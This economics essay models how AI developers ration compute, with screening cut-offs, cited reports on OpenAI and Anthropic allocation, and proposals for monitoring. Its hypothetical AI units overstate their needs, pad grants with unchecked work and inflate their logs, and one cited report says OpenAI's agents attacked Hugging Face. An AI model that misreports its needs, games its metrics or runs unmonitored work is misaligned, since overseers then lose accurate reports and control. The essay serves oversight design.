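The shadow price of compute is the value of an hour in the best use that doesn't get it. Suppose headquarters has 300,000 GPU-hours to allocate among five possible jobs and rents its machines for $3 an hour.

| Job | Hours needed | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | $900,000 | $9 |
| B | 120,000 | $840,000 | $7 |
| C | 80,000 | $480,000 | $6 |
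| D | 90,000 | $450,000 | $5 |
| E | 50,000 | $175,000 | $3.50 |

Jobs A, B and C use up the pool. Any further hours would go to D, so the shadow price is $5 an hour. Job E would make a profit at the rental price, but D would make better use of the hours, so headquarters refuses E because hours are scarce. Only the amount headquarters demands above $5 is a screening premium.

Suppose a job is worth $550,000, the value of 110,000 GPU-hours at $5 an hour, and needs between 80,000 and 120,000 GPU-hours. The best cut-off for these numbers was 95,000, so headquarters should grant no more than that. This means requiring $5.79 of value per hour, which is $2.79 more than the $3 rent. Scarcity accounts for $2 of the difference and screening for 79 cents.

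If headquarters used the rental price instead, it would value the job at 183,000 hours and never refuse a request. It would grant 120,000 hours every time and lose 10,000 hours on each grant.

The people asking for compute would normally supply the values in the table, and they have a reason to exaggerate. Market prices are a rough check on these values. If headquarters can rent out its spare hours, an hour is worth at least what a customer would pay. If it can also rent more machines, the shadow price can't stay far above the market price for long. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A large developer could therefore still buy more, although new capacity takes time to arrive. Epoch AI expects the top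 developers' share to grow, which would make this check less useful.

Headquarters could also ask its staff which resources they would give up to keep others. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute to keep advanced coding agents for three months. A separate question about headcount had a median answer of 40 per cent. The survey covered 101 research staff, according to a Russian summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

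If a team has 1,000 GPU-hours a day for each researcher, that answer values one researcher's agents at 300 of those hours. This gives only the relative value of two uses of compute, so headquarters would still need to know what the 300 hours could have produced. The survey question was also about losing all the agents at once, and a researcher might give up a lot of compute to avoid that but very little for one more hour of agent time. Respondents also didn't have to give up any compute when they answered.

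### How AI developers divide compute

The available reports mostly describe scarcity. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kim that compute had been scarce inside the company for many years. "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation," he said. In September 2026, OpenAI said that compute was a limiting factor for research and might matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

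The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that executives had often denied requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or had granted too little to validate the research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account, saying that long-term research still took up most of the company's compute and included hundreds of projects proposed by researchers.

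If the first account is right, the small grants were worse than refusals, because they used up hours without producing an answer. The executives seem to have preferred other uses for scarce machines, and neither account suggests that they suspected researchers of overstating their needs.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised the team 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute in between. Managers routinely rejected the team's flex requests, and a lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded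 the team in May 2024 and did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The sources were anonymous, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, also said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. One source told Kahn that the team never learned how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent in each of the four years, or 1 or 2 per cent in the first three and the rest in the last. A promise that could be met mostly in the fourth year is almost impossible to enforce before then. As with the credits, the reported refusals seem to reflect priorities under scarcity, and none of the sources attributed them to doubts about what the team needed.

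Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures on its own research in September 2026. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes to track compute allocation, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the compute for AI-driven research.

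These shares don't show whether Anthropic turned down any safety work. The company pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company also counted compute as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Estimating the forgone surplus would require Anthropic to publish what its teams and agents asked for as well as what they received.

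Usage figures also don't show why some researchers use more compute than others. At API list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October 2026, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. The heavy users may have had better projects, or they may have let their agents run longer than the work required.

Some developers have deliberately limited compute for safety reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training of its latest models after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, developers should move compute from that research to applications or safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which such a slowdown cuts capabilities research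 from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute.

A pause of this kind would make sense even if headquarters knew exactly what each job needed, so it isn't screening. None of these reports describes a developer that refused worthwhile jobs to discourage overstated requests, so the loss from such refusals has to be calculated.

### One hundred AI units

Suppose 100 AI units each have a job worth 110 thousand GPU-hours at the shadow price. Each job needs between 80 and 120 thousand hours, with every amount in that range equally likely. The units know their needs, overstate them whenever they can, and fill whatever they receive with extra work. (All amounts from here on are in thousands of GPU-hours.)

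The odds are the same as for the single project with costs between 80 and 120, so each total is 100 times the earlier average. The possible surplus is 1,125, and a single cut-off of 95 loses 281 of it.

At $5 an hour, the forgone surplus is $1.4 million. Valuing the hours at the $3 rent would raise the estimate to $14.2 million, ten times as much, because all 62.5 refused jobs would then appear very profitable. The estimated cost of rationing therefore depends heavily on the shadow price.

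Headquarters can do better if it can estimate from its logs what each job needs. If it can place every job in the right band (80 to 90, 90 to 100, 100 to 110, or 110 to 120), it can set a separate cut-off for each band. This extension is the author's own and doesn't come from a published model.

In the lowest band, headquarters should grant 90 to every unit, since even the most demanding job leaves a gain of 20. In the next band, it should grant 100 to every unit. Between 100 and 110, the best cut-off is 105, which excludes half the jobs, and above 110 no job is worth funding.

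| Policy | Jobs funded | Headquarters' gain | Slack | Forgone surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off of 95 | 37.5 | 563 | 281 | 281 |
| A cut-off for each band 10 wide | 62.5 | 813 | 281 | 31 |
| A cut-off for each band 5 wide | 68.8 | 953 | 164 | 8 |
| Full information | 75 | 1,125 | 0 | 0 |

Bands 10 wide eliminate nearly nine tenths of the forgone surplus but leave total slack unchanged. Headquarters gives the smallest jobs less excess compute, but it also funds 25 more jobs and gives those excess compute too. Slack falls only when the bands are narrower than 10.

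Honest mistakes in the logs do little harm. If one job in ten is placed one band too low, its unit can't accept the offer, and headquarters' gain falls from 813 to 781. If one in ten is placed one band too high, the gain falls to 769. Both gains are still well above 563.

Deliberate manipulation is more serious. A unit that needs 85 may run extra work for a while so that it appears from its logs to need 95, and its limit then rises from 90 to 100. If all the units in the two lowest bands did this, headquarters would gain only 438, less than with a single cut-off. So headquarters should sort jobs by features that the units can't change, or by test runs on copies that have no stake in the result.

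Logs also omit some of the jobs that matter most. If headquarters has always capped jobs at 95, it has no records of completed jobs that needed 105. It has to estimate that part of the range by doing trial runs or funding some jobs it would normally refuse. Much of the remaining data would be available if companies followed Dean and Larsen's proposal to log every workload in GPU-hours, with its owner and the agent that started it, and to estimate how much compute stands idle.

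Bands also require more compute. Headquarters grants about 3,560 under the single cut-off and 6,060 under the wider bands. If the extra 2,500 must come from other good projects, the shadow price rises. If it reached $5.50 an hour, each of these jobs would be worth only 100. Headquarters would then fund everything in the lowest band, half of the next, and nothing above it. It may need to repeat the calculation a few times until the shadow price matches the amount it grants.

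### When unaccounted compute is dangerous

The analysis so far counts headquarters' loss from an hour of slack as only what the hour could have earned elsewhere. Headquarters may consider the loss greater if it doesn't know what a group of AI agents is doing with spare compute, because the agents could be running work that nobody has checked.

Suppose headquarters counts an additional penalty of h for each hour of slack. The condition for the best cut-off becomes

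v − c\* = (1 + h) F(c\*) / f(c\*)

This extension is also the author's own. It has the same form as the earlier rule for slack that partly benefits the firm, but its multiplier is above one.

| Penalty h | Cut-off | Jobs funded | Headquarters' gain before the penalty | Slack | Forgone surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 37.5 | 563 | 281 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 30 | 540 | 180 | 405 |
| 1 | 90 | 25 | 500 | 125 | 500 |
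| 3 | 86 | 15 | 360 | 45 | 720 |

At h = 1, headquarters funds a quarter of the jobs. Forgone surplus rises by 219, but the loss from the stricter limit looks small in headquarters' own accounts because its gain before the penalty falls by only 63 while slack falls by more than half.

Better information can reduce both slack and forgone surplus. With h still at 1 and bands 10 wide, the best limits for the three lowest bands are 90, 96.7 and 103.3. Slack is then 194 and forgone surplus is 153, both lower than under a single cut-off of 95 with no penalty.

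It is hard to say what h should be, but the compute used for monitoring is one possible starting point. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, OpenAI says that monitoring may use about 20 per cent as much compute as the inference (the running of a trained model) that it checks. If headquarters could monitor only slack, h would be 0.2 and the cut-off 93.6.

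Headquarters can't tell slack from needed work, though, so it would have to monitor every hour it grants. That makes all compute a fifth more expensive and lowers the best cut-off to about 86. At that higher cost, even a fully informed headquarters would stop at about 92 instead of 110, so much of the fall is unrelated to screening. Monitoring costs also don't include the harm from whatever the monitors miss, which could be far larger.

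### Losses the example leaves out

Reviewing requests delays jobs, which can reduce their value. A job that needs 90 and is worth 110 has a surplus of 20. If waiting for the next quarterly budget reduces its value by a tenth, the surplus falls to 9. If review delays reduce the value of each of the 37.5 funded jobs by 3 per cent, the total loss is 124, nearly half the loss from refusals.

A few jobs may be worth far more than the rest. Suppose one of the 100 jobs is worth 5,000, and neither headquarters nor the units can tell which. A cut-off of 95 has a 62.5 per cent chance of excluding that job, for an expected loss of about 3,060, more than ten times the forgone surplus in the original example.

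If headquarters knows that one job in a hundred is like this, it should use the average value, about 159, and raise the cut-off to 119. It would then refuse almost nothing. The spending cap in Hu and colleagues' model was also loose when the possible gain was large. A strict limit therefore suits routine work, such as converting files or repeating known tests, better than open-ended research.

Safety work may also benefit people whom headquarters doesn't count. Suppose 10 of the 100 jobs are safety research, each worth 110 to headquarters and 60 to everyone else. The cut-off of 95 excludes 6.25 of them on average. Headquarters would record a forgone surplus of 28, but the total loss, including the loss to everyone else, is 391. If headquarters counted the outside benefits, it would value each of these jobs at 170 and refuse none of them.

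But a generous limit for safety work gives units a reason to describe other work as safety research. Dean and Larsen expect similar trouble in classifying compute, since many projects serve both safety and capabilities. They suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. That would make false labels riskier and show outsiders what kind of safety work gets funded.

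Researchers whose requests are refused may leave. The Irish Times links the departure of several senior staff to OpenAI's shift of resources away from experimental work. When a researcher leaves, the company also loses the projects she would have proposed later, and a count of GPU-hours includes neither loss.

A refused team might rent machines outside the company. The job then still goes ahead and its surplus isn't lost, but headquarters pays for it from another budget. The team may also run jobs that aren't worth their cost. If all 62.5 refused units in the example were rented outside at the same price, the worthwhile jobs would recover the forgone 281, while those that need more than 110 would lose 125.

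Outside compute matters more when unaccounted compute is the main worry. Lowering the cut-off from 95 to 90 reduces slack by 156 but turns away 12.5 units that need about 92.5 each. If more than about one in seven of them got those hours from a source headquarters can't see, the lower cut-off would increase unaccounted compute. Dean and Larsen list external compute among the loopholes that worry them most. A headquarters with a high h therefore has to control outside access before it lowers the cut-off.

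### Trials that measure the loss

Headquarters can measure forgone surplus by funding a random sample of the requests it would otherwise refuse, much as a firm could with projects below its hurdle rate. It should not ask staff to estimate the loss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed isn't the same as the company's.

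An earlier METR experiment offers a better design. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how 16 experienced programmers listed 246 tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. They made these forecasts before METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools, so they couldn't adjust the forecasts to fit the outcome. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster, but they had been 19 per cent slower. The tools date from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

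In the 100-unit example, headquarters could offer 95 to everyone and then give 110 to one in twenty of the units that decline, chosen at random. Some units that need slightly less than 95 would then decline in the hope of being chosen, and headquarters' gain would fall by about 30. Headquarters would also learn nothing about the loss, because the chosen units would fill their grants with extra work and every sampled job would appear to need exactly 110, with no surplus.

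Headquarters should therefore audit the sampled jobs closely and grant only what each one needs. A unit then has no reason to falsely decline 95, because the draw can't give it any slack. Headquarters would audit about three jobs per round and fund about two, which would bring in 14 before the cost of the audits. After ten rounds it would have funded about 19 jobs, enough to estimate their average surplus to within about 2.

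Such a small sample would probably miss the exceptional projects. If one job in a hundred is worth 5,000, headquarters would wait about fifty rounds on average before funding one through the sample. It could sample more heavily from open-ended research, where exceptional results are more likely, and adjust the totals to account for the heavier sampling.

Before the draw, headquarters should record how many hours each unit requested, how many an independent forecaster expected it to need, and how valuable the requester and a reviewer thought the job would be. It should also record whether it would normally refuse the request because the machines are full or only to avoid granting more hours than the job needs, because screening causes the loss only in the second case.

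While the jobs run, headquarters needs a meter the agents can't alter, and a record of idle hours and the shadow price at the time. Afterwards, people who don't know which jobs won the draw should judge the results, because reviewers may mark a job down if they know headquarters had rejected it. Research can take months to prove useful, so they may have to judge it again later.

Headquarters should also track what happens to the requests that lost the draw. Some units will run a smaller version, try again next quarter or find compute elsewhere, and others will drop the idea. If half of the refused jobs go ahead anyway at full value, the surplus lost to the limit is only half of what the sampled jobs suggest.
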